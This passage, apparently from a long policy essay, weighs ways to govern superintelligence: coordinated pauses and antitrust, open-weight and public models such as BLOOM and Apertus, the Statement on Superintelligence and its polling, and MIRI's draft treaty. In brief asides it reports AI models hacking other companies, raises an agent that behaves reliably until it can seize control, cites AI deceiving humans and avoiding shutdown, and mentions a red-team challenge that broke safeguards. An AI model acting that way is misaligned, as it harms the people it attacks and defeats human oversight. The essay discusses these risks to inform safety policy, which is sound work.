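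Competition law is a harder obstacle. When rivals agree to hold back a product, regulators usually call it a cartel, even if the rivals have a respectable reason. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. AI developers could say that their agreement makes products safer, unlike the car makers', which kept cars dirtier. But they would still be agreeing to slow down, and customers would wait longer for better models.

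In *Coordinated pausing*, Alaga and Schuett study one such agreement. When a model fails a test for dangerous abilities, its developer pauses some of its work and the others are told to pause related work too. They resume only once they have analysed the danger and put safeguards in place. In the four versions described, developers pause voluntarily under public pressure, sign an agreement to pause, hire the same auditor and all pause if any model fails, or are required by law to run the tests and pause. Alaga and Schuett find the idea promising but single out competition law as an obstacle.

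Setting common standards by law largely avoids the antitrust problem, because companies that obey the same law haven't made a deal with one another. The other versions would probably need an exemption or official approval. Amodei acknowledges this when he calls some forms of coordination legally challenging and asks for government support. Trump signed the Accord, which covers the companies' regular meetings on standards, but it is voluntary and his signature doesn't change the law.

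### Promises that companies have withdrawn

In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause training more capable models if its safety measures couldn't keep up. It withdrew that promise in a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The company argued that the world could end up less safe if a careful developer stopped while less careful ones carried on.

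That reason has some force, and it is also why supporters want common standards. A company that is cautious alone falls behind. But if a pledge lapses when a rival is close, it doesn't apply in the situation that Bostrom and others worry about most. The Accord's other signatories could use Anthropic's argument to leave it, and none would face a penalty.

Both companies have since slowed some of their own work. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September to work on safety and security. Anthropic has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, according to Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'*. These delays are evidence that a leading developer will sometimes slow down without a law requiring it, but they were short, and each company chose when to start and stop.

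Amodei adds that Anthropic would stop altogether if it believed that nobody could build AI safely. Mowshowitz asks how Amodei would find out that nobody could. OpenAI says it would give up on superintelligence if building it meant that people lost control of their future, and that every frontier developer should promise the same. As with its 2018 offer to help a rival, OpenAI would itself decide whether the condition had been met.

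## Open models and publicly run projects

Even with common standards, a few companies would still own the most capable models and decide who may use them. Supporters of open models want anyone to be able to inspect, run and alter the technology. The *public AI* movement also wants public bodies to build some of it. Both groups believe people gain influence by having the technology themselves, without waiting for a seat on a board or a vote in an assembly.

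### The case for spreading the technology

Yann LeCun's main worry is that almost everything people read will soon reach them through AI assistants. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, quotes his view that proprietary systems, which will "mediate everyone's digital diet", are a much greater short-term danger than any imagined catastrophe from the misuse of open ones. He has often compared assistants to newspapers, and thinks a democracy will need many assistants for the same reason it needs many papers with different outlooks. A company in California can't build an assistant for every language and culture, but if it publishes a model's weights, people elsewhere can adapt the model.

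Mark Zuckerberg makes a broader argument about power in Meta's essay *The Future is for Everyone* (10 August 2026). If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, he writes, that person would have an unfair advantage in court even when in the wrong. If everyone had one, courts would be fairer than they are now, when one side often has more skill and money. Likewise, if only one person had a cybersecurity superintelligence, they could break into almost any system, but if everyone had one, they would use it to strengthen their defences.

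Zuckerberg also argues that no single superintelligence could be good to everybody, because people want incompatible things. This is a serious objection to a joint monopoly such as MAGIC, where someone would have to choose the superintelligence's instructions even if the scientists could make it follow them perfectly.

However, the court example works only if the lawyers are about equally good. Meta plans to offer free versions to billions of people and auction extra computing power. A large company could still buy far more legal work than a tenant it was suing could.

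Self-improving AI is a harder problem for Zuckerberg's argument. He accepts that such a system might learn to get 100 times as much intelligence out of the same electricity, and so outweigh everyone else combined. If it runs on a share s of the world's computing power and uses it k times as efficiently as everyone else, it outweighs the rest when ks > 1 − s, or s > 1/(k + 1). If k is 100, a 1 per cent share is enough. Zuckerberg wants companies to spend enough on self-improvement to keep up with one another, while devoting most of their computing power to people's own goals. But even giving people 99 per cent of it would not preserve the balance unless they also got the more efficient methods.

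Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, asked what made Meta think anyone could control something "exponentially smarter, faster, and more capable". He also pointed to recent incidents in which AI models, including Meta's own, had hacked other companies, according to WTOP News' *Zuckerberg manifesto sketches out Meta’s ambitions for world-changing AI technology* (2026). Zuckerberg's answer is that billions of people won't adopt agents they don't trust, so wide adoption will mean that developers have solved alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the goals people intend. But wide adoption wouldn't prove this, because an agent could book flights and draft letters reliably for years and still behave differently once it had a chance to take control.

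### Public AI

B Cavello, director of emerging technologies at the Aspen Institute, an American think tank, describes public AI as open-source AI with public access, public accountability and lasting public goods. Access includes the ability to build models for local needs. Accountability includes giving the public a say in which abilities developers should create, as well as rules against harm. In an August 2026 interview with Mother Jones, an American magazine, Cavello compared the goal to electricity, where a utility has a duty to connect everyone and private firms still compete on top of that service.

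Reliability is part of the appeal of open and publicly run models. When Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, customers everywhere lost access at once. Cavello wants infrastructure that nobody can withdraw so suddenly. A university that ran an open model on its own computers would still have been able to use it.

Sam Altman and Senator Bernie Sanders have each proposed some form of public ownership of AI companies. Cavello thinks relying on shares comes close to giving up on regulation, and would prefer to reserve 20 per cent of each data centre for public uses.

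Current AI, a partnership of governments, companies and other organisations, funds technology in the public interest. Its AIPotluck initiative brings together developers of different open-source components so that the public can access every stage of building an AI system. Current AI started at the Paris AI summit in February 2025 with about $400 million in pledges, a small sum for this industry. According to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026), Meta put $1 billion into a fund just for American communities, as part of an effort to calm opposition to its data centres.

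### What open weights leave out

People can run an open-weight model privately, study how it works inside, and *fine-tune* it, which means training it further on their own examples. Fine-tuning takes far less computing power than the original training, so universities and small firms can do it.

A model's weights don't show what it was trained on. CSET explains that researchers may need the training data to explain a model's answers, and that to reproduce the model they need almost all its components and a record of the process. *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (Linåker, Osborne and colleagues, 2025), for example, describes how outside researchers found that certain rare pieces of text make models fail in strange but repeatable ways, partly because the text hardly appeared in training. This explanation is much easier to check when the training data are public. Ai2,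 an American non-profit that publishes its data, used the finding to improve its own models.

The Open Source Initiative, which maintains a widely used definition of open-source software, requires more than open weights for a model to count as open source. Developers must also release their code and either the training data or a sufficiently detailed description of it, all under open licences. Many well-known models don't qualify. Meta's Llama licence requires the largest users to get special permission, and an interviewee from the Chinese company Ant Group told Linåker and colleagues that people in mainland China could not apply for it.

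Computing power doesn't come with the weights either. A school may have the legal right to run a large model but lack computers that can handle it. Users of the weights also have no influence over what the developer builds next.

### BigScience and BLOOM

BigScience tried to involve outsiders while it was still planning its model. It ran for about a year and a half from January 2021 and produced BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion parameters, about the same size as OpenAI's GPT-3.

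The idea for the BigScience project came from conversations between Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face and the organisations behind Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer with nearly 2,700 graphics processors. Akiki, Pistilli and colleagues explain in *BigScience* (2022) that companies were training most large language models in private, with no oversight from other researchers or from the people the models might harm. The French state provided the computing power through a public grant. Hugging Face provided much of the labour, with 12 to 45 employees working on the project full time.

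*BLOOM* (Le Scao, Fan and colleagues, 2022) reports that more than 1,200 people registered for the project, including linguists, lawyers, philosophers and anthropologists as well as computer scientists. Hundreds contributed directly to something the project released. Participants came from 38 countries, with the largest number from the United States. Linåker and colleagues give 66 nations and 250 organisations. Their figures may include everyone who signed up, whereas the organisers' map of 38 countries covers only the 308 people with a recorded contribution.

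The organisers first sent 200 to 300 personal invitations, then put out an open call that attracted around 1,000 people. They approached grassroots groups, national libraries and universities outside their own networks while the goals could still change. They wanted to avoid "helicopter research", in which a few distant institutions direct and own work about other people's languages. They also tried to recruit diverse leaders, and asked participants what would make chairing a group easier.

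The number of working groups grew from ten to thirty. Some chose the model's design or ran the training, while others gathered data, tested the model or dealt with law and ethics. Members could join several groups, and the chairs held a joint call every two weeks.

Groups were supposed to decide by consensus, dealing with every concern from participants who were directly affected or had relevant expertise before moving on. Most discussion was in writing so that people in different time zones could join in, though the organisers found live meetings better for subtle points. Few people helped write the ethical charter until there was a first draft. The organisers used a questionnaire to adopt the latest version, which let them reach busy participants but left less room to discuss individual points.

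Ideally, participants would have agreed how to govern data before looking for sources, and found the sources before preparing the text. But the supercomputer's schedule set a fixed deadline, so they had to do much of this in parallel, "with more or less success", as Akiki and colleagues admit.

Although BigScience worked by consensus, Hugging Face's chief scientific officer had the final say, and only Hugging Face dealt with the supercomputer's administrators, according to Linåker and colleagues. An interviewee from EleutherAI, a volunteer-based research group that had built open models earlier, thought that running BigScience by committee took too much time and work. BigScience falls somewhere around partnership on Arnstein's ladder, because participants shaped the data, the tests and the charter, but Hugging Face could overrule them.

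BigScience trained BLOOM on 1.6 terabytes of text in 46 human languages and 13 programming languages. It released the model with its code under a Responsible AI License, which lets people use and alter the model but forbids a list of harmful uses. Because of these restrictions, BLOOM does not meet the strict definition of open source, which requires allowing use for any purpose. The restrictions are also hard to enforce against someone who has downloaded the weights anonymously.

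Le Scao and colleagues describe BLOOM's results as competitive on a wide variety of benchmarks and say they improved after further training on many tasks. On English tasks in HELM, a set of tests from Stanford University, BLOOM roughly matched the original GPT-3, a closed model from 2020, but did worse than newer closed models such as OpenAI's InstructGPT. English tests put BLOOM at a disadvantage because it was trained on many languages. Even so, a public collaboration was only about two years behind the leading companies, at a time when EleutherAI was the only other non-corporate group outside China building large language models.

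BigScience didn't become a permanent rival to those companies. Contributors took its code and techniques to the AI companies Mistral and Cohere, and Hugging Face used what it had learned to improve its own platform. This spread skills widely but didn't give people a say over later models.

### Switzerland's Apertus

Public institutions can also build models themselves. In September 2025, the Swiss universities EPFL and ETH Zurich and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released Apertus, in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. They trained it on about 15 trillion tokens from more than 1,000 languages, with about 40 per cent of the data not in English, and left out websites whose owners had opted out of AI training. They published the weights, the training code, intermediate versions of the model and the means to reconstruct the training data.

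Apertus gives outsiders much more to inspect than Llama does. The project also gives Switzerland a team that can train a large model from scratch, so the country doesn't depend entirely on a foreign company's next release. But the developers compared Apertus mainly with other open models, and it has never been close to the best closed ones. Researchers at public institutions made the main decisions. The Swiss public paid for much of the work but didn't vote on it, although voters can replace the politicians who fund those institutions.

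### How 14 open projects make decisions

BigScience's mixture of wide participation and central control is common. Linåker and colleagues interviewed 17 developers from 14 open language-model projects in North America, Europe, Africa and Asia. To choose the projects, they started with the 250 most downloaded models on Hugging Face that met certain conditions, then added several community projects they knew of because the list had left such projects out. One researcher sorted each transcript by theme and a second checked the result.

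They found five ways of organising a project:

| Who leads | Examples | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| One company | Llama, Hugging Face's SmolLM | The company |
| One research institute | Singapore's SEA-LION, Ai2's OLMo | The institute, with some influence from partners and donors |
| Several research institutes | Germany's OpenGPT-X | The partners, under a grant agreement |
| Volunteers with a non-profit | EleutherAI's Pythia, Poland's Bielik | A core team, while volunteers run side projects |
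| Volunteers with a company | BLOOM | Working groups, with the company having the final say |

Outsiders' involvement varied by project but was generally lower before a model's release. Pretraining requires rare expertise, expensive computing power and a fixed plan, so collaboration at that stage was mostly between selected partners. A member of the Bielik team said its own staff did most of the training because few people in Poland had the necessary skills. Developers also collaborated relatively little with outsiders on the later training that makes a model useful and sets its behaviour, partly because they regard those methods as a competitive advantage.

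Participation widens quickly after a model or dataset is released. GoTo, an Indonesian company, built a customer-service assistant that speaks Javanese and Sundanese on top of SEA-LION. When a Chinese institute published a set of training examples, outside developers used it to train more than 130 models within three months. Volunteers can also help before release if the task suits them. More than 3,000 people contributed to Aya, a model for 101 languages, and many were keen to help because existing models had left out their language.

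The study is small, and its interviewees described their own projects. One of its four researchers works for Hugging Face, which led two of the projects in the table. But a bias toward Hugging Face is unlikely to explain the finding that the company kept the final say over BLOOM, and interviewees from very different projects described the same obstacles before release.

### Meta's releases and the gap with closed models

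People who build on a company's open model depend on that company to release the next one. In 2024 Zuckerberg wrote that open source was necessary for a positive AI future, and Fortune (2025) noted that Meta had released more of its best models than most large technology companies. In 2026 Meta declined to publish the weights of Muse Spark, its first model from a new laboratory, citing safety concerns (eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against ‘Closed’ AI*).

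With his August essay, Zuckerberg released the weights of Muse Glimmer, a model that runs on a personal computer with a single graphics card. He also promised to release the weights of a version of the more powerful Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks. The Nightly's *What you need to know from Mark Zuckerberg’s 6500-word vision* points out that users can alter Glimmer but don't get everything that went into making it. Meta now releases some models and keeps others, deciding model by model.

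Zuckerberg has given Meta's board the power to approve the safety criteria for releases and to review whether each model meets them. He says that neither he nor anyone else should decide alone how Meta deploys superintelligence. The board's power is a check on daily decisions, but it would be weak in a serious dispute because he controls most of the shareholder votes that elect the board.

The access that open weights provide also depends on how good the models are. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models took about three months on average to catch up with the best closed ones. A year earlier, it had put the gap at about a year. Both estimates predate the leading closed models of 2026, and neither could include models that companies had built but not released. In Meta's essay, Zuckerberg writes that competitors copy innovations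 within months and that even a two-month lead is very valuable, which suggests that the gap is still short.

If open models are only a few months behind closed ones, people without a frontier developer can have nearly the best technology. But a dangerous ability in a closed model could also soon be available to anyone who wants it, and competitors would stay close together, which Bostrom has argued can make a race more dangerous.

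### A release cannot be undone

The main objection to open weights is that a developer can't take them back. If a company discovers that criminals are misusing a closed model, it can block their accounts, add a filter or switch the model off. CSET notes that once people have copied a model's weights, the developer can't control who has them, and users can fine-tune the model to remove its safety features. CSET also quotes the Centre for the Governance of AI, which accepts that open-sourcing has brought large benefits for most software so far, but argues that some highly capable models may soon be dangerous enough for the risks to outweigh the benefits.

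Zuckerberg replies that defenders can use the same models and have more computing power to run them on. He thinks widely used open-source software has proved more secure because more people look for its flaws. He points out that Hugging Face used open models to repair weaknesses after it was attacked in July. He also proposes that companies give the government early versions of new models during training, so its engineers can find and fix flaws before release.

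This is a fairly good answer for cyberattacks, at least where somebody can install a repair quickly. But many hospitals and small firms run old software that nobody updates, and an attacker needs only one weakness. The answer also assumes that the danger comes from people. Chan and Ortutay (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*, note that Zuckerberg published the essay days after a Meta model hacked another company.

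The answer is much weaker for biological weapons, because a vaccine takes far longer to make and distribute than a software fix. Zuckerberg says that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and have rarely done so, perhaps because there is little money in it. He would focus on controlling physical materials, which he expects to be easier than controlling knowledge, and on approving new treatments faster. He would change the strategy if harmful cases began to appear. Meta could then stop publishing new weights, but the old ones would still be on thousands of computers.

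A better reply is to judge each release by how much danger it adds. If people can already download a model with the same abilities, releasing another adds little danger, and withholding it gives up the benefits of release but does almost nothing for safety. This supports releasing models somewhat behind the frontier, but not the first model that can help an amateur build a biological weapon. Meta seems to accept some such limit, given its earlier decision on Muse Spark.

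### Access without control

The other objection is that being able to use a model doesn't give anyone control over its development. By the time the weights are public, the developer has already chosen the data, the abilities and the level of risk. Someone who downloads the model can change their own copy, but can't change the decision to build it. The open ecosystem is also very unequal. Linåker and colleagues cite a finding that 1 per cent of the models on Hugging Face account for 99 per cent of downloads.

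Supporters can answer that access lets customers who dislike a company's terms move to an open model, which limits what the company can impose on them. Access also builds expertise. A country whose engineers have spent years adapting models is better placed to train its own, or to tell whether a company's safety claims are true. These are real forms of power, and some are more useful to a small country than one vote among 193 countries.

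Publicly run projects give citizens more say than open models do, because citizens can influence what gets built as well as how they use it. Apertus shows that a small, rich country can run such a project at a moderate scale. A government would need tens of billions of euros to do so at the frontier, based on the estimate for a European "CERN for AI", and it would become another competitor in the race.

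Leaving doesn't help someone who objects to the danger itself. The girl in Azerbaijan could get a free tutor and an excellent lawyer from an open model, but she would still share the risk if someone else built a superintelligence that nobody could control. Open models and public projects let more people build advanced AI, but they don't give anyone the power to stop it from being built.

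## No superintelligence without scientific consensus and public consent

Some people think that, before any other arrangement is made, stakeholders should decide whether anyone may build superintelligence at all, and that nobody should build it until stakeholders have agreed.

### The case for asking whether first

Joint projects, common standards and open models are all ways of building advanced AI, and none of them gives participants who don't want superintelligence a way to reject it. Vox's *AI that’s smarter than humans?* complained in 2023 that a handful of chief executives had decided for everyone that superintelligence should exist, and that the public debate was only about how to control it.

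People can usually withdraw a new technology if it turns out badly. If developers lost control of a superintelligence, people might not get a second chance, so even fair oversight would come too late if governments set it up afterwards.

Requiring consent before superintelligence is built also gives the public more bargaining power. As long as building is allowed by default, a developer loses nothing when talks about safeguards fail. If it needed permission, it would have to persuade people that they would share in the benefits and that the safeguards worked. So even people who expect to say yes have a reason to support requiring consent.

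It is hard to get a yes or no on whether to build superintelligence, because many people's answer depends on how developers would build it. A conditional prohibition avoids this problem by making the answer no until developers have met certain conditions.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

On 22 October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, the non-profit that had organised the Asilomar conference, published its *Statement on Superintelligence*. The statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is both broad agreement among scientists that development "will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in".

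The signatories include five Nobel laureates, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, and the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, and Susan Rice, once Barack Obama's national security adviser, both signed. Prince Harry signed too, as did the Pope's adviser on AI and a retired chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff. By late July 2026 the Statement had 71,390 signatures, 5,000 of them from a petition by the campaign group Ekō. The signatories aren't a representative sample of the public, but their politics are unusually varied.

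In *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), Russell describes the proposed prohibition as only a demand for adequate safety measures, "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". Several other signatories want developers to make AI tools for particular problems in medicine or science, and think this doesn't require superintelligence.

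The Statement is very short and doesn't specify who would enforce the ban or judge whether developers have met the conditions. It defines superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks, but the institute's press release uses "most", which is a much lower threshold. A law would have to choose one of these thresholds and stop some work well before it is reached, because developers can't tell exactly what a model will be able to do before they train it.

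### The poll published with the Statement

Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports an online survey of 2,000 American adults, conducted between 29 September and 5 October 2025, with a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points. Respondents first read a description of "superhuman AI" as systems that significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks. They also read that proponents expected enormous benefits, that critics warned of extreme risks, and that many researchers believed AI could go from expert level to superhuman within months or even weeks.

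Thirty per cent said nobody should ever develop superhuman AI. Another 34 per cent would allow it only after confirmation that people could control it and make it safe, according to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*. Sixteen per cent were content with normal business development or wanted it as fast as possible, and Bryson Gillette classed another 16 per cent as ambiguous. Transformer's publisher receives money from the Future of Life Institute.

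The institute's press release combined the first two groups and said that 64 per cent opposed development until scientists agreed it was safe, although nearly half of those people had said superintelligence should never be developed. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, claimed that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". He seems to have subtracted from 100 the 5 per cent who wanted development as quickly as possible. That counts people who were undecided or happy with ordinary commercial development as opponents of a race.

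The split matters for the Statement's second condition. If scientists reached a consensus that superintelligence was safe, and everyone stuck to what they had told the pollster, the 34 per cent would join the 16 per cent already in favour, bringing support to 50 per cent. Adding everyone in the ambiguous group would raise it to 66 per cent, just short of two-thirds.

The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) also reports who respondents thought should decide. International scientific organisations came first, national government agencies a very close second, and technology companies fourth.

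### How wording changed the answers in 2026

In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute, an American polling and research group, put several choices to the same 1,007 likely voters from online panels. The results, reported in *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), show how strongly support for a ban depends on the alternative.

| Choice | For the first | For the second | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory safety standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |
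| Temporary ban or no regulation | 63% | 17% | 20% |
| Mandatory safety standards or temporary ban | 66% | 21% | 13% |

Voters preferred the ban to no regulation by a wide margin, but they preferred standards to the ban by three to one. However, this ban was far broader than a ban on superintelligence, because it would have covered every system more powerful than today's until research proved such systems safe. The standards required guardrails to prevent AI from evading human control, so a voter who believed those guardrails would work had little reason to want a ban as well.

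In the same survey, 82 per cent agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they could demonstrate control over it. This wording is close to the Statement's first condition but does not include the word "ban". Survey respondents tend to agree with statements they are given, so the figure is probably somewhat high, but only 8 per cent disagreed.

Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* reports on a September poll by the firm Data for Progress. Likely voters supported the proposed bill by 68 per cent to 25, with 63 per cent of Republicans in favour. The bill would pause advanced AI until a new federal regulator had set rules, and would ban superintelligence permanently. Voters had to give one answer to both parts, so the poll didn't measure support for the permanent ban alone.

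People give milder answers when asked about AI in general. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on a September survey of 2,051 adults, found that very few Americans wanted to stop AI completely and that most preferred to slow it down, partly because they thought the country had to compete with China. In a Quinnipiac University poll about two weeks later, 30 per cent wanted to pause the development of powerful AI until someone could assess its safety, and 47 per cent wanted to slow it for the same reason, according to El Balad's *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي*. Another 14 per cent wanted to keep the current pace, and 5 per cent wanted to speed up.

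The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that 64 per cent of respondents to an October poll by the Associated Press and NORC thought AI was developing too fast. That figure happens to match the 2025 result, but the question was about pace, and someone can want slower development and still want superintelligence. The finding closest to the Statement's own question is in Mousicos's *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (2026), which reports that over half of American voters oppose companies building superintelligent AI.

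Together, the polls are good evidence that most Americans oppose an unregulated race to superintelligence and want proof first that it can be controlled. But they only weakly support the claim that most Americans want a permanent ban, or would choose any kind of ban over strict standards.

### A draft treaty from MIRI

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California, have worked out what enforcing a prohibition would require. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a coalition led by the United States and China. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both stopped, someone else would probably catch up within a couple of years, so the halt has to cover every country.

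The two governments would be the first members of an Executive Council, which could later admit others. Every member would have to agree to any new decision, and each could veto the decisions of a technical body that ran the system day to day. Other states would join the treaty without a vote on the council.

The treaty would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, the same limit as MAGIC's. Runs above 10²² FLOP could start only after American and Chinese inspectors at the site had both approved them in writing. Companies could still offer their existing models but could not use more than 10²³ FLOP to train them further. The main limit is low enough to forbid training DeepSeek-R1 again, a Chinese model from January 2025 that took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

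Better algorithms would weaken this limit, as they would MAGIC's. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, after five years a training run at the limit would match one that uses 243 times as much computing today. The treaty would therefore also ban research that leads towards superintelligence and restrict mid-sized training runs to approved methods.

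Verification would begin with finding the world's AI chips. Intelligence agencies and police would combine sales records, data on electricity use, whistleblowers' reports and short-notice inspections. Any cluster larger than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. A cluster of 16 running at full speed would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. Officials would check on research by interviewing the scientists, which is practical because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills. Countries that defied the treaty would face export controls and sanctions, and then other measures to disrupt their work.

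Scher and colleagues are frank about the costs:

- the world would forgo useful AI, and companies and financial markets would lose money;
- the United States would give up its lead;
- inspections could leak secrets;
- governments could abuse their powers to monitor chips and researchers.

They think the abuse of power is a smaller danger than the present course, which might leave between one and ten people in control of a superintelligence. They also say the political will for the treaty doesn't exist yet, and describe a version governments could introduce in stages, starting with transparency measures.

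The vetoes create a weakness that Scher and colleagues don't resolve. If secret or permitted research made training more efficient, the technical body's director could lower the limit at once, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. Either government could therefore veto the lower limit, which would in effect loosen the treaty because developers could train more capable models under the old limit.

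### When the limit would end

Scher and colleagues expect the halt to last perhaps decades. They suggest lifting it once researchers have a multi-year record of solving alignment problems and agree that their methods work, and once strong controls on misuse and an internationally monitored project to build AI are in place. They don't list public support, so the most detailed plan for a prohibition covers only the first of the Statement's two conditions.

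*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, a July 2026 paper, looked at the terms for ending eight earlier treaties or sets of treaties, including the main nuclear agreements and the Paris climate agreement. None specifies the conditions under which it would have achieved its purpose. They mostly provide for early withdrawal by individual states, as when the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002.

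The paper finds that the conditions easiest to check are often poor guides to the danger. Everyone can see when a fixed date has arrived, but developers could spend the preceding months preparing to race. A period without AI accidents is also easy to observe, but it would be weak evidence about more powerful systems. Someone who wanted to keep the ban in place could also cause an accident on purpose.

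A council of experts could judge safety more accurately, but it would need good tests. In one trial the paper describes, testers spent 3,000 hours trying to get harmful output from an AI system, and no one succeeded in all ten test cases. After the developers opened the challenge to anyone, several people did so within five days.

Another possible exit from the ban is a global joint project, with the ban still in force for everyone else. The ban and the project would then be two stages of one plan. But the project would still have to decide when it was safe to build superintelligence. And if the treaty required a particular country to take part, that country could keep the ban in place by staying out.

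The paper recommends that an agreement among the NATO countries and China set a five-year limit. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limit, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and social upheaval. The governments would have to agree to these conditions. If they couldn't, they could extend the limit by two years or end it. A member could leave in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, roughly the shortest time anyone has taken to build a frontier data centre.

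These terms may make governments more willing to sign, but they appear to reverse the Statement's default. The Statement's ban continues until developers meet the conditions, whereas the paper's limit would apparently end after five years if governments could not agree on anything.

### What would count as scientific consensus

Scientists are still some way from a consensus. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of researchers from leading AI conferences, in which 38 per cent saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at everything.

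A consensus rule would have to set the share of experts who must agree and the level of risk they must agree on. Imagine a council of 100 on which 90 members put the chance of catastrophe at one in a thousand and the other ten put it at 20 per cent. Most people would call this a broad consensus, but the average estimate is about 2 per cent, a risk few would accept on a flight. Requiring unanimity would let one stubborn member block development.

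The council's membership would be just as contentious. Many of the people who best understand frontier models work for the companies that make them and own shares in those companies. The council would lose their knowledge if it left them out, but making them members would give votes to people who stand to profit, so they could instead give evidence without voting.

The Statement also requires agreement that development "will be" safe, which covers both whether a safe method exists and how carefully the developer behaves. Computer scientists have no special expertise in judging whether a company or government will keep its word. They also cannot decide how much risk is acceptable. The second condition is useful because it leaves that decision to the public.

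### Strong public support, and in which countries

Public support is hard to measure even in one country. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, support for the same kind of ban was 63 or 21 per cent depending on the alternative offered, so whoever chose the options on a ballot could largely determine the result. One safeguard would be to ask voters to rank several options, including strict standards, and to ask again after a year or two to see whether their answers had changed.

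According to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, public opinion data exist for a few countries, such as the United States and Britain, but are sparse in most of the world. In a country whose government controls the press, a favourable poll would also be weak evidence of what people would think after an open debate.

The Statement doesn't specify which public it means. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that the world votes on lifting the ban, with votes in proportion to population:

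| | Population | In favour | Votes in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| India and China | 2,880 million | 70% | 2,016 million |
| United States | 347 million | 35% | 121 million |
| Everyone else | 5,003 million | 52% | 2,602 million |
| World | 8,230 million | 58% | 4,739 million |

A global majority has agreed to superintelligence, but almost two-thirds of people in the United States, the country most likely to build it, have refused. If lifting the ban required a majority in every country, the ban would stay. Even if Americans changed their minds, a majority voting no in Tuvalu would be enough to keep it, and that would take fewer than 5,000 people.

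Requiring a majority in every country gives the most protection to people who would bear a risk they had not accepted, but it also lets a tiny group deny everyone else a cure for cancer. The European Union uses a compromise for many of its laws, requiring the support of 55 per cent of the member states, representing 65 per cent of the population. The vote in the example would fail that test too, because only 58 per cent of the population was in favour.

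### Should people vote on a technology?

Most respondents to the 2025 poll saw benefits in superhuman AI, with 67 per cent saying that solving major scientific problems was a good reason to develop it. Those who knew more about what AI can already do were more worried. Among the best informed, 79 per cent considered possible extinction a good reason not to build it, compared with 48 per cent of the least informed. These results count against the objection that voters fear anything new and might have rejected electricity or vaccines.

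That comparison is weaker than it looks. Bryson Gillette measured knowledge partly by whether people knew that AI can already deceive humans and act to avoid being shut down, so people who had heard about the dangers scored higher. Among those who work in AI, 52 per cent supported unrestricted development. This may be because familiarity reduces fear, or because their salaries depend on AI.

A better reply is that governments already ban some technologies without waiting to see their effects. Scher and colleagues give the example of blinding laser weapons, which an international protocol prohibits. Electricity was adopted without a public vote, but a town could close its power station if it regretted building it.

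Using today's AI products isn't the same as choosing superintelligence, though others argue that the market already reflects what people want because hundreds of millions of them use AI. Customers choose products mainly for what they do for them, and a person can sensibly buy something and still vote to restrict it, as many drivers do with cars. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports an October 2026 survey in which 50 per cent of Americans said AI was good for them personally, while 57 per cent said it was bad for society.

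A more serious objection to delay is that people would die while waiting for cures that superintelligence might provide. About 60 million people die each year, or 0.7 per cent of the world's population. Even if superintelligence would prevent all of these deaths, which is a very generous assumption, a delay would be worthwhile for people now alive if each year of it reduced the chance of extinction by more than 0.7 percentage points. A ten-year halt would therefore have to cut the risk by more than 7 points, so a cut from 10 per cent to 1 would be enough, but a cut from 10 to 5 would not. More realistic assumptions about medicine would favour waiting, as would any weight given to future generations and the benefits of narrower AI, which the MIRI treaty would allow. But the case for delay depends on researchers using the time well, and a ban on much AI research might make that harder.

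Finally, a ban could reward whoever defies it. This is a strong argument against one country stopping by itself. Scher and colleagues accept it, which is why they want a worldwide agreement with inspectors. They also concede that verification might fail, and that leaders might one day have to choose between letting a secret project win and leaving the agreement so they can build superintelligence themselves. Public consent in the countries that obey a ban would not protect them from a country that secretly broke it, so whether a ban is wise depends heavily on how soon inspectors would discover the secret project.

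## A national or closed project

A government that expects others to break a ban may decide to build superintelligence first. Some Americans want their country to do this, alone or with close allies. They think admitting more parties would make the project slower, easier to spy on and more likely to finish second.

### The case for keeping others out

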